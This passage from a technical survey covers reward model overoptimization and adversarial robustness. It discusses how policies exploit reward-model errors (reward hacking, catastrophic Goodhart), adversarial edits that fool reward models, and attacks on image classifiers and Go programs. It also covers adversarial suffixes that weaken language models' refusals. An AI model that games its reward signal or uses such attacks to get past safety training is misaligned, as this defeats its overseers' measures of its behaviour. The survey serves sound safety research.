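Developers can also collect new preferences during training and retrain the reward model. If a policy covers the distance *d* in *k* equal stages with a fresh reward model for each, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts an extra gain of β*d* log *k*, assuming α and β stay the same. Going from one stage to two would add as much gain as going from four to eight. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, likewise reports that repeated retraining slows overoptimization but brings smaller gains each time.

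Overoptimization also occurs in methods that skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula describing overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgments as the gold standard. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) summarizes that work as showing that a model with 6.9 billion parameters overoptimized less than one with 1 billion.

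### What a synthetic gold model cannot show

Gao and colleagues' curves show how far a proxy differs from the gold model, but the gold model can itself differ from what people want. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball. A gold model trained on such feedback would also reward appearing to grasp the ball, and the curve would show an improvement.

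The gold model and the proxies also had the same GPT-3 architecture, so they may have made some of the same mistakes. Where both overrate a response, their scores rise together and the experiment does not detect the overoptimization. True quality could therefore peak before the gold score does. The gold model is also a learned concept, so it may be wrong about the unusual responses at the far end of the curve.

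Finally, the policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. Gao and colleagues warn that their curves might not hold for systems that can.

### When does a penalty on distance protect the target?

Developers usually try to prevent overoptimization by subtracting a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward. In Gao and colleagues' experiments this KL penalty worked much like stopping early. The policy settled at a shorter distance, but its gold score was no higher than that of an unpenalized policy at the same distance. (They caution that the result may depend on their training settings.)

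*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that whether such a penalty can protect the target depends on how quickly extreme errors in the reward model become rare. In the paper, the reward is *U* = *V* + *X*, where *V* is the true value of a response and *X* is the reward model's error. The error is heavy-tailed if, as *x* grows, the probability of exceeding *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential *e*^(−*tx*) with *t* > 0, and light-tailed otherwise.

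Suppose a policy behaves normally except that it occasionally writes a response with a very large error. It could raise its average reward by about 10 by writing responses with an error above 1,000 in 1% of cases, or above 1,000,000 in 0.001% of cases. The table gives each policy's KL divergence for two kinds of tail.

| Chance that an error exceeds *x* under the initial policy | Error above 1,000, 1% of the time | Error above 1,000,000, 0.001% of the time |
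|---|---|---|
| *x*⁻³ (heavy) | 0.15 nats | 0.0003 nats |
| *e*⁻ˣ (light) | 9.9 nats | 10.0 nats |

With the heavy tail, the policy can get the same reward with almost no KL divergence by making its rare responses more extreme. At least 99% of its responses are no better than before, so the average true value need not improve. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed reward with a finite average, some policy has an arbitrarily high reward and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. They call this result catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. With a light tail, a small KL divergence allows only a small rise in reward.

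A penalty on Laidlaw and colleagues' χ² measure would discourage the heavy-tailed policies that a KL penalty allows. χ² would be about 100,000 for the first of these policies and 100 million for the second.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error *X* and the true value *V* are independent and light-tailed, and *V* has no upper limit, then relaxing the KL penalty makes *V* grow without limit. Under these conditions, a reward model can be quite inaccurate and still be safe to optimize.

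Independence is a demanding condition, as a variation on one of their examples shows. Suppose true value is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model scores very good and very bad responses exactly, but it makes random errors with a standard deviation of 2 on middling responses, those with a true value between -1 and 1. The errors have light tails and average zero at every level of quality. Yet a response that scores 8 is almost certainly a middling one with a large positive error, because a response with a true value of 8 almost never occurs. The responses that pass a threshold have an average true value below 1, however high the threshold is.

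Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two open reward models, with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, to see whether the scores were heavy-tailed or light-tailed. On text from a chatbot, the larger model's scores were light-tailed and nearly normally distributed. Its scores on random text were harder to interpret. A direct search for high-scoring text also found nothing as extreme as the theorem requires. A policy that used the search's best result 1% of the time would have diverged from the original policy by 13 nats and gained less than 0.03 in average reward.

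If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, Gao and colleagues should not have seen the gold score fall. Kwa and colleagues think the errors are not independent of quality, because pushing a policy towards responses with large errors may also push it towards features that make those responses worse. Other explanations are possible. For example, OpenAI's reward models may have heavier tails, or the search may have missed extreme values. In any case, Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

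### Overoptimization with newer models

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the gold-model design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, *M*, from 600 to 300,000, and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-*n* reached with up to 8,192 draws. The gain grew roughly as √(log *M*). If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log *M*), increasing *M* from a thousand to a million would raise it by only 41%.

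Their theory explains why the growth might be so slow. Each comparison gives information only about the responses in it, so *M* comparisons can identify at best the top response among about 2*M*, and the maximum of many draws from a bell curve rises very slowly as the number of draws increases. The formula fitted the results for all three proxy sizes, even though a pretrained reward model should do better because it can generalize to responses it has never seen. For the smallest proxy, growth in line with log *M* fitted about equally well, but growth in proportion to *M* or √*M* did not.

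In a second new experiment with larger judges, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, 2026) trained language models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to compare short stories, with a 32-billion-parameter gold model that had learned from Reddit votes. Some judges gave a verdict immediately, and others reasoned first. Each judge then supplied the preferences for training a policy.

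Larger judges generally trained better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. With a 4-billion-parameter policy and judges that answered without reasoning first, the average Elo rating of the five best snapshots rose from 1467 with a 4-billion-parameter judge to 1513 with 8 billion and 1630 with 14 billion. On the usual Elo scale, the gold model would rate stories from the policy trained with the 14-billion judge above those from the policy trained with the 4-billion judge about 72% of the time. Among judges that reasoned first, the 14-billion-parameter judge did slightly worse than the 8-billion one.

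A judge's accuracy was a poor predictor of how good a policy it would train. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often at every size, but they trained the worse policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. In a separate test, a judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version of itself with 82.3%. These results count against Gao and colleagues' tentative idea that equal error on held-out comparisons means equal robustness.

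Policy size also mattered more than in the earlier experiment. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, gold ratings peaked around step 130 for the 8-billion-parameter policy, around step 320 for the 4-billion-parameter policy, and around step 460, near the end of the run, for the two smaller policies. Larger policies may have found the judge's mistakes sooner. When the judge answered without reasoning first, larger policies did better.

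The evidence for a difference between the two kinds of judge is weaker than the evidence for an effect of size. The judges differed in training method as well as in whether they reasoned, and the gold model also answered at once, so it may have favoured judges like itself. When Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare the resulting stories, it preferred those produced with the answer-at-once judges in 42 of 80 cases, close to even.

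There is also reason to doubt the gold scores. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy's highest-rated snapshot began with the same line. A judge that is given only two stories for a single prompt cannot detect this repetition, but a person reading the policy's stories would quickly notice it.

### Small edits and direct search

Editing text directly can expose reward model errors that training a policy would rarely reach. *reWordBench* (2025) altered the responses in RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, in ways that should not change which response is better, such as paraphrasing. Every leading reward model it tested was brittle. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes large drops in accuracy from minor edits, some of them designed for code, mathematics or safety questions.

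The drops show that reward models can fail without much optimization pressure, because these edits were not found by searching for each model's worst mistakes. Training a reward model to give similar scores to similar texts made it more consistent, and policies aligned with it produced better outputs according to language-model judges.

Tamber and colleagues applied much stronger pressure. They took 100 questions on which the reward models ranked the good answer above three rejected ones, then edited each rejected answer until it outscored the good one or the search reached 512 steps. One search made crude changes to letters and words, another used the reward model's gradients to choose replacements, and a third chose words that fit the context. In a separate test, they inserted an unrelated sentence into the good answer and counted any rise in its score as a failure.

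The first three reward models in the table are from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, which was trained on 26 million preference pairs. Tamber and colleagues trained the other two on far less data.

| Reward model | Crude edits | Gradient-guided edits | Edits that fit the context | Unrelated sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, 26 million pairs | 86.0% | 86.3% | 95.0% | 0.46% |
| 3B, 26 million pairs | 57.3% | 68.3% | 89.7% | 0.56% |
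| 8B, 26 million pairs | 84.0% | 88.0% | 93.7% | 2.01% |
| 3B, smaller dataset | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| 3B, smaller dataset, combined adversarial training | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

Robustness did not rise steadily with size. The 3-billion-parameter model resisted the three searches best, while the 8-billion one was about as easy to fool as the 1-billion one. Unrelated sentences fooled the 8-billion model more often than the other two. With only one model at each size, the 3-billion one might just be unusually good. But an eightfold increase in parameters brought no clear improvement, even with a very large set of preferences.

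This does not contradict Gao and colleagues, because a larger reward model may make fewer mistakes on text that a policy usually writes and still make many that a direct search can find. High success rates also partly reflect how long the search ran, so the number of edits it needed is informative. The search needed an average of 198, 347 and 215 crude edits for the three sizes, which gives the same ranking.

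The amount of preference data may have helped more than model size. The models in the second and fourth rows were built from the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and the one trained on 26 million preference pairs was considerably harder to fool. The datasets also differed in quality, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Training reward models on their own mistakes

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) introduced Adv-RM, a method that trains one model to write responses that a reward model overrates. It looks for responses that score higher than a good ordinary response but have high uncertainty, as estimated from two reward models. High uncertainty suggests that the text is unusual and probably poor. The researchers added about 1,000 of these responses to the preference data as the worse response in each pair, then trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds,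 the attack no longer succeeded.

A failed attack may only mean that the search was too weak. Tamber and colleagues show this with a document-retrieval model they had trained to resist crude edits. A search of 128 steps fooled it in 9% of cases, but a wider search of 512 steps fooled it in 78%. Adv-RM's result shows that its reward model improved against one method of finding mistakes, but Tamber and colleagues point out that nobody had tested that model against standard attacks.

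They combined four kinds of adversarial training instead: crude edits, gradient-guided edits, inserted sentences, and small changes to the numbers that represent each word inside the network. The combination mattered because resistance to one attack often did not carry over to another. As the last two rows of the table show, success rates fell by about 30 percentage points for crude and gradient-guided edits, and inserted sentences almost never raised the score. Edits that fit the context still succeeded 97% of the time, but took an average of 83 steps instead of 49. Accuracy on ordinary comparisons barely changed, from 63.3% to 62.9%.

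The adversarially trained model was about as resistant to crude and gradient-guided edits as the model of the same size trained on 26 million preference pairs. If that comparison holds up, training on a reward model's mistakes can partly substitute for a very large amount of ordinary data.

The improvement also carried over to policy training. Tamber and colleagues used ordinary and adversarially trained reward models, each with 8 billion parameters, to train a chatbot of the same size. The adversarially trained reward models produced policies that stayed closer to the starting model, and a language-model judge preferred those policies' answers. With the stronger of two KL penalties and a medium amount of adversarial training for the reward model, the judge preferred the resulting policy's answer 46.1% of the time and the ordinary policy's 39.9%, with ties for the rest.

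With more adversarial training, the reward model did slightly worse than the ordinary one on held-out preferences, but the policy trained with it still won by a similar margin. The benefit is therefore unlikely to have come only from better grading of ordinary responses. Tamber and colleagues interpret the results as a reduction in reward hacking, which is consistent with the shorter distances, but the margin is small and Gemini 3 Flash was the only judge. If it overrates certain styles, as other judges do, some of the margin could reflect stylistic differences that people would not value.

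## Do scale and pretraining make image classifiers and game-playing systems robust?

Image classifiers are the best-studied case of learned concepts under attack, and the results are easier to interpret than those for reward models because anyone can check whether a picture still shows a cat. Pretraining, extra data and larger networks have all made classifiers more robust, but in the main experiments they helped only when combined with adversarial training, and progress slowed well short of human performance.

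### A change too small to see

Most of this research uses CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs that each show one of ten things, such as a cat, a truck or a ship. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels and is stored as 3,072 numbers, three per pixel. In the standard test, an attacker who has the network's weights may change every number by up to 8/255 of its range, or about 3%, which a person would usually not notice. Robust accuracy is the share of test photographs that the network still labels correctly after the attack.

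The attacker follows the gradient to find a change δ that raises the network's loss *L*, a measure of how wrong its output is. Adversarial training puts the same search inside the training process:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le 8/255} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

For each image *x* with label *y*, the attacker looks for the most damaging change, and the developer adjusts the weights θ to keep the damage small.

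Any published robust accuracy is an upper limit, because a stronger attack might lower it. One network in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (Xie and Yuille, 2019) kept 38.1% accuracy against a 10-step attack but only 2.1% against a 2,000-step one. Researchers now usually report results against AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks introduced in 2020.

The test is lenient in that the attacker has to stay close to a real photograph, whereas Nguyen and colleagues' searches could end at any image. A classifier that passes might still give its highest score to an unrecognizable image.

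### Pretraining and extra photographs

By 2019, researchers had found that image networks trained from scratch for long enough often did as well as pretrained ones. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, argued that pretraining still improves robustness and uncertainty estimates. They pretrained a network on a shrunken version of ImageNet and then fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy rose from 45.8% to 57.4%, while ordinary accuracy stayed at about 87%. In a smaller network, removing the 153 ImageNet categories most related to CIFAR-10 lowered robust accuracy by only about one point, so little of the gain depended on having seen similar objects.

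However, both stages used adversarial training. Hendrycks and colleagues report that pretraining without it did not provide substantial robustness. Their experiment shows that robust features can transfer from one task to another, but the network first had to learn them through adversarial training. Developers normally pretrain large models without it.

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, found the same pattern with extra data. They collected 500,000 unlabelled photographs similar to those in CIFAR-10, used an ordinary classifier to predict their labels, and trained a new network on both sets.

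| Training on CIFAR-10 | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, 500,000 extra photographs | 96.4% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Adversarial, after adversarial pretraining | 87.1% | 57.4% |
| Adversarial, newer method | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| Adversarial, newer method, 500,000 extra photographs | 89.7% | 62.5% |

These figures come from attacks of different strengths. Carmon and colleagues note that an attack with 1,000 restarts, run on a tenth of the test set, reduced the pretrained network's robust accuracy from 57.4% to 52.9%. But differences between attacks can't explain the second row, where a large amount of extra data produced the most accurate classifier in the table, with no robustness.

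Why should robustness need more data than accuracy? Carmon and colleagues use a simple model from earlier work by Schmidt and others. Each input consists of *d* numbers that average +1 for one class and −1 for the other, with a great deal of noise, and the learner averages its examples to estimate a weight for each number. If *n*₀ examples are enough for reasonable accuracy, then reasonable accuracy against changes of size ε takes roughly

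$$n_0\cdot\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$$

examples. If *d* is a million times *n*₀ and ε is 0.25, that is about 60 times as many.

When a classifier is trained on few examples, each of its weights is mostly error. On an ordinary input, these errors push the output in random directions and largely cancel. An attacker can shift each number in the input slightly, choosing the direction so that all the errors push the output the same way. More examples shrink the errors and so weaken the attack. Carmon and colleagues prove that the additional examples need no labels, and their experiments support this. On a dataset of house numbers, replacing guessed labels with the true ones raised robust accuracy by at most one percentage point.

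### Deeper and wider networks

Xie and Yuille studied depth on full-sized ImageNet photographs. Going from 152 to 338 layers raised robust accuracy by 2.4 points under adversarial training, but raised ordinary accuracy by only 0.5 points under ordinary training. Robustness was still improving at 638 layers, although ordinary accuracy had levelled off at about 200. They credit Madry and colleagues with showing earlier that wider networks are also more robust. They argue that attacked images are more varied than ordinary ones, so networks that seem large enough for normal classification are too small to fit the attacked images.

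The training method mattered more than the depth. Leaving ordinary photographs out of the training data raised the 152-layer network's robust accuracy from 20.9% to 39.2%. When Xie and Yuille instead trained a network on ordinary photographs and used attacked ones only to retune its normalization layers (which rescale the activity inside the network), its robust accuracy was zero. Greater robustness came with lower accuracy on ordinary photographs, which fell from 78.9% with normal training to 62.3% with training on attacked photographs alone.

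### Patterns that predict well and that people don't see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that accurate classifiers are fragile because standard datasets contain many non-robust features. These are patterns that predict the label very well, but that people can't make sense of and a small change to the image can reverse. Training a network only for accuracy doesn't discourage it from using them.

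Suppose that each of the 3,072 numbers in a photograph, on a scale from 0 to 1, averages 0.02 higher for cats than for dogs and varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.2. Nobody would see the difference. But the average of all 3,072 numbers has a standard deviation of only about 0.0036, so a classifier using this average would be right 99.7% of the time. If an attacker lowered every number by 0.031, as the standard test allows, the classifier would misclassify nearly every cat as a dog.

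More photographs of the same kind would not fix this classifier, because the pattern it relies on is real and would hold in the new photographs too. This may be why extra data helped Carmon and colleagues' network only when adversarial training penalized reliance on such patterns.

Non-robust features also help explain why an attack on one network often works on another. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes how networks with different designs and training data learn the same features, because those features carry information reliably present in real images. These shared features can include patterns that people don't use.

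### What a smooth fit requires

A network resists small changes if its output changes slowly as the input changes. The Lipschitz constant, *K*, is the fastest rate at which the output can change. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that a network with *p* parameters can't fit *n* noisy examples of *d* numbers each, more closely than the noise would allow, unless (ignoring constants and logarithms)

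$$K \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

Their proof, roughly, starts from the fact that in a space with many dimensions, a function that changes slowly is nearly constant over most inputs. If it equals 0 on some inputs and 1 on others, the smaller of the two shares has a probability of at most about *e*^(−*d*/*K*²). To fit *n* random labels, a function has to take its rarer value many times, which for any single function has a probability of about *e*^(−*nd*/*K*²). A network with *p* parameters can express about *e*^*p* meaningfully different functions, so for one of them to fit the labels, *p* has to be at least about *nd*/*K*².

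Fitting *n* examples takes only about *n* parameters, but fitting them smoothly takes about *nd*, where *d* is the number of values in each example. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs of 3,072 values each, so fitting them takes about 50,000 parameters and fitting them smoothly takes about 154 million. Photographs probably vary in effectively far fewer than 3,072 ways, which would make the second number much smaller.

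The theorem is a good reason to think that small networks can't be both accurate on noisy training data and smooth. It doesn't guarantee that large networks will be smooth, because it shows only that a smooth solution needs many parameters, and ordinary training may find one that isn't smooth. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) lists the theorem's conditions, which include noise in the labels and a technical requirement on how the inputs are spread out. The theorem also doesn't apply to a network that never memorizes the noise in its training data. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) proves versions for other settings, such as networks with several outputs.

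Smoothness also guarantees nothing about strange images that are far from any photograph.

### How far would more compute go?

In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) adversarially trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10 and looked at the best robust accuracy for each amount of training compute. It grew as

$$\text{robust accuracy} = C\cdot(\text{compute})^{0.01}$$

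With that exponent, ten times the compute raises a robust accuracy of 60% to about 61.4%. Reaching 90% would take around 10¹⁷ times as much, but this estimate is unreliable because the exponent is rounded and they fitted the formula over only about two orders of magnitude of compute. The formula also has no ceiling, so it would eventually predict accuracies above 100%. Their best network reached 60.14%, and they could not quite reproduce a published result of 63.58% with what appeared to be the same recipe.

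Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used far more data. Image generators supplied up to hundreds of millions of synthetic photographs, and the researchers varied the number of parameters *N*, the number of photographs *D* and the quality of the photographs. With perfect synthetic data, their formula for the loss is

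$$\text{loss} = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

A larger network shrinks the first term and more data shrink the second, but *E* remains however much of either the developer adds.

The formula indicated that earlier networks were too large for their data. A 79-million-parameter network trained on more data then beat the previous 267-million-parameter one, 71.59% to 70.69%, with the same training compute. With a larger budget, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71%, a record at the time. Debenedetti and colleagues used only a million synthetic photographs, so the very slow growth they found probably reflects limited data as well as the difficulty of the problem.

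However, Bartoldson and colleagues projected that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, and that reaching that level with existing methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That is roughly a billion times the compute of their best network, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips. The projection extends far beyond anything they trained, so better methods could make it obsolete, but it is evidence against the idea that scaling alone will solve the problem.

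### When people fail the test too

The test itself, rather than the networks, may cause the ceiling near 90%, because people also mislabel some of the attacked photographs. Bartoldson and colleagues asked three people to label the 2,629 attacked photographs that their best network got wrong. On average, they labelled about 64% correctly, 25 percentage points lower than for the same photographs before the attack. If people labelled all the other attacked photographs correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the projected ceiling.

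The researchers judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid because the original label no longer fit. Some had become ambiguous. In 39% of the invalid images, most people and the network gave the same wrong answer, because the attack had changed the image into a recognizable picture of something else. Leaving out the invalid images raised the network's score to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

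The study was small, and all three people were members of the research team. The match between the two ceilings could also be a coincidence. But on the images that remained valid, the network was still 17 points behind.

Other experiments suggest that attacks designed for networks can affect people more directly. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, found that images that fool many different networks also influenced the answers of people who had little time to look. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, also report an effect on people. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* instead tested whether people can predict the label a machine will give, and found that they often can.

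There is also evidence against a close match between people and networks. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that their agreement varied widely from person to person and image to image. Much of it seemed to come from people making educated guesses based on features such as colour, with only a few answers to choose from. Agreement fell to near chance when such factors were controlled for.

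It seems fairer to compare a learned concept with the judgment of a careful person, who has plenty of time and can call an image ambiguous, than to require the original label on every attacked image. Some attacks really do change what the image shows, so the original label may no longer be right. Matching a hurried person is too lenient if the target is what people would judge on reflection.

We don't know how reliable human judgment is under stronger pressure. The attacks in Bartoldson and colleagues' study searched for the network's mistakes, and the same search can't be run on people because nobody can follow a gradient through a human brain. People might do much worse against a search aimed at them, which would support Soares's objection to treating human-level judgment as good enough.

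### Image robustness in 2025 and 2026

The experiments above date from 2024 or earlier, and most of the networks were small by current standards, but later work has not overturned the results. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who has broken many proposed defences, says that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose steadily until 2020 and then levelled off over the next four years, despite more than 9,000 papers on adversarial examples. He also shows that changing one character of the attack code cut one published defence's accuracy to 5%. In 2025, *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, by Rando, Zhang and colleagues, still described robustness to small changes as largely unsolved.

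The most direct recent test of pretraining is from March 2026. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, examined the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to a class. They started from random noise, followed the gradient until the network was confident, and repeated this many times. They then measured how many directions the resulting images varied in, using

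$$d_{\text{PR}}=\frac{\left(\sum_j\lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

where each λ is the variance in one direction. If the images vary equally in *k* directions and not at all in the others, the result is *k*. Real photographs of a CIFAR-10 class gave about 10. An ordinary network's confident images gave about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. If the images a network calls a cat fill nearly the whole space, almost any picture has one of them close by, which would explain why tiny changes are enough.

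CLIP, a 2021 model trained on a massive collection of captioned images, had the same problem. It scores how well a picture fits a caption, and real photographs score about 0.3 on a simple caption such as "an image of a cat". The search found images that scored at least 0.6 but looked like noise to people. These images varied in more than 135,000 of 150,528 directions, compared with about 20 for real photographs. Searching with a caption made of random letters gave much the same result. Broad pretraining on human captions did not make CLIP's concepts robust to direct search, although newer models might do better.

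Among 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the more robust ones had smaller sets of confident images. The most robust network's set still varied in about 250 directions. For a few classes, such as horses and deer in a network with 71% robust accuracy, the search ended at recognizable pictures. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that a network can't become robust unless the number of directions falls to about the human level. The correlation supports this conclusion but doesn't prove it, since adversarial training could cause both the greater robustness and the smaller sets. Starting every search from noise also makes noise-like images easier to find.

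A newer approach is to give a model more computation when it answers. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that this can make models that handle images and text much more robust, provided that their training has prepared them to use the extra computation. Better performance on ordinary images did not necessarily carry over to attacked ones, and most of the models tested were small.

### Superhuman play in Go

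Image classifiers still make mistakes that people wouldn't. The board game Go is a good test of whether a system far more skilled than people would be robust, because programs play it much better than any person and the rules determine who has won.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Using less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, their program won more than 97% of games against it at superhuman settings. It won by leading KataGo into positions where KataGo made serious blunders, not by playing Go well. The strategy also worked against other superhuman programs that their program had never trained against, and human experts could use it to win consistently without help from a computer.

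KataGo learned mostly by playing against itself, so it faced a strong opponent throughout training, but that opponent shared its blind spots and nothing in training led it to steer games towards them. KataGo's estimates of who was winning were excellent in the positions that strong play produces and badly wrong in some that strong play almost never reaches. This failure is evidence against the idea that enough skill makes a system robust. It doesn't refute the argument that human data produces human-like concepts, because KataGo did not learn from human concepts.

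In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng and colleagues (2024) then tried to repair the weakness. They considered Go unusually favourable for defenders, partly because playing well under attack does not inherently require playing worse in ordinary games. They wanted a program that would not make mistakes people can easily correct and that no opponent trained with little compute could reliably beat.

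Researchers tested three ways to defend KataGo against the attack: training it on hand-made positions like those the attack produces, training it repeatedly against new adversaries, and replacing its convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the original design was at fault. Some defences stopped the original attack, but newly trained adversaries beat all three. In one case, the attackers fine-tuned their program with 8% of the compute used for the defence, and it won with a slight variant of its original strategy. The defended program had apparently learned to handle the positions it trained on without correcting the underlying error in how it judged them.

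## Do larger language models resist attack better?

Language models, unlike KataGo, learn from human text. They come in families whose members differ mainly in size, so researchers can test the effect of size by running the same attacks on small and large models. Larger models often resist them better, but size alone is not a dependable defence.

### The same attacks at many sizes

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues tested two families of open models. The ten Pythia models were all trained on the same 300 billion tokens of text, so comparing them is a fairly clean test of the effect of size. They had between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters after the researchers replaced each model's output layer with a two-way classifier. The Qwen2.5 models they tested are newer and much stronger, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers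 estimate that each was trained on more than 10 trillion tokens.

They fine-tuned each model on 20,000 examples of a task with two possible answers. The six tasks were to decide whether an email is spam, whether a film review is positive, which of two chatbot conversations is more helpful, which of two is more harmless, whether two passwords match, and which of two words is longer. They used only the first four with Qwen2.5. A seventh task tested whether the chat versions of Qwen2.5 refuse harmful requests.

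The attacks added a short, usually meaningless string to the end of the text. As in the standard attack success rate, the researchers counted only texts that the model had judged correctly before the attack. Otherwise, small models would look less robust simply because they make more mistakes even without an attack.

On film reviews, the attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On the word-length task, size made no visible difference. On spam, the 6.7-billion-parameter model was easier to attack than the 124-million-parameter model. In the Qwen2.5 family, size seemed to help somewhat on film reviews and harmlessness but not on spam, and any benefit on helpfulness was unclear.

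Size mattered less overall in Qwen2.5 than in Pythia, partly because the Qwen2.5 models span a narrower range of sizes. Howe and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5's enormous training set, much of it generated by larger models, also contributed.

Refusal was the only Qwen2.5 task on which robustness rose steadily with model size. The chat versions had already gone through safety training, and the researchers think the larger ones learned more from it.

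The helpfulness results are hard to interpret because the classifiers were poor at the task. The smallest and largest Pythia models both scored about 61% on ordinary examples, where chance is 50%. If a model classified some examples reliably and the rest at random, 61% accuracy would mean that nearly two-thirds of its correct answers were right by chance, and an attack that changed those answers would reveal little about how robust a learned concept is.

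### What more attack compute buys

The trend with the attacker's effort was much cleaner than the trend with size. If ρ is the share of attacks that succeed and κ is the compute spent on each one, the results roughly followed

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}=10^{b}\kappa^{a}$$

where *a* and *b* depend on the model, the task and the attack. Suppose that *a* is 1 and that an attack succeeds 1% of the time. With ten times the compute it would succeed about 9% of the time, with a hundred times about 50%, and with a thousand times about 91%. A low success rate in a test is therefore little comfort if a later search can run much longer.

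Attacks needed more search steps to succeed against larger Pythia models, but about the same number against Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. Each step also takes more compute on a larger model, because the search has to run the model. In most comparisons, extra compute helped the attacker less against larger models. The exceptions included one of the attacks on spam classifiers, where larger models did worse in both families.

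### Training on attacks

Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers adversarially. In each round they attacked the current model, added 200 of the resulting texts to a pool, and trained on a mixture of attacked and ordinary examples. On several tasks, attack success fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, and further rounds brought it below 5% at every model size. Accuracy on ordinary text usually stayed the same or improved, whereas in Xie and Yuille's image experiments, making models more robust clearly reduced their accuracy on ordinary images.

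Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer examples, to reach a given level of robustness. They still needed more compute in total, because each round used more. A larger model that started with an advantage kept it but did not increase it.

Adversarial training used little compute compared with pretraining. On the spam task, an attack using a millionth of a Pythia model's pretraining compute succeeded about half the time before adversarial training. It succeeded less than 10% of the time after adversarial training that used a hundred-thousandth of the pretraining compute.

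A developer can't know every future attack, so the researchers also tested the trained models on attacks that differed from those in training.

| Attack in training | Attack in the test | Effect of model size |
|---|---|---|
| Strong search, string at the end | Weaker search, string at the end | All sizes improved, with no advantage for large models |
| Random strings at the end | Strong search, string at the end | Small models benefited more |
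| Strong search, string at the end | Strong search, string most of the way through the text | Large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved slowly or levelled off |
| Strong search, string at the end | Strong search, string at the beginning | No size reliably resisted |

The third row is good evidence that scale helps, because the larger models had learned something that applied beyond the exact attack they were trained on. But the position of a meaningless string has nothing to do with whether an email is spam, so a model with a robust concept of spam should pass the fourth test as well as the first. Even the largest models did not. The defended Go programs failed in much the same way.

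### Could defence eventually win?

To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues plotted the compute a developer spends on adversarial training, *D*, against the compute an attacker then needs per input to succeed 2% of the time, *A*. Both axes are logarithmic, so a straight line with slope *s* means that

$$A=c\,D^{s}$$

where *c* is a constant for each model size. At a slope of 1, doubling the training compute would double the attacker's cost. Every slope they measured was below 1. With an illustrative slope of 0.5, the developer would have to spend four times as much to double the attacker's cost, and a hundred times as much to raise it tenfold. The slopes were worse for the developer when the attack differed from the one in training.

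Encouragingly, the lines for larger models lie higher on the plot. For the same amount of adversarial training compute, a larger model takes more compute to attack. If this continues as models grow, Howe and colleagues argue, attacking a sufficiently large model could eventually take more compute than defending it.

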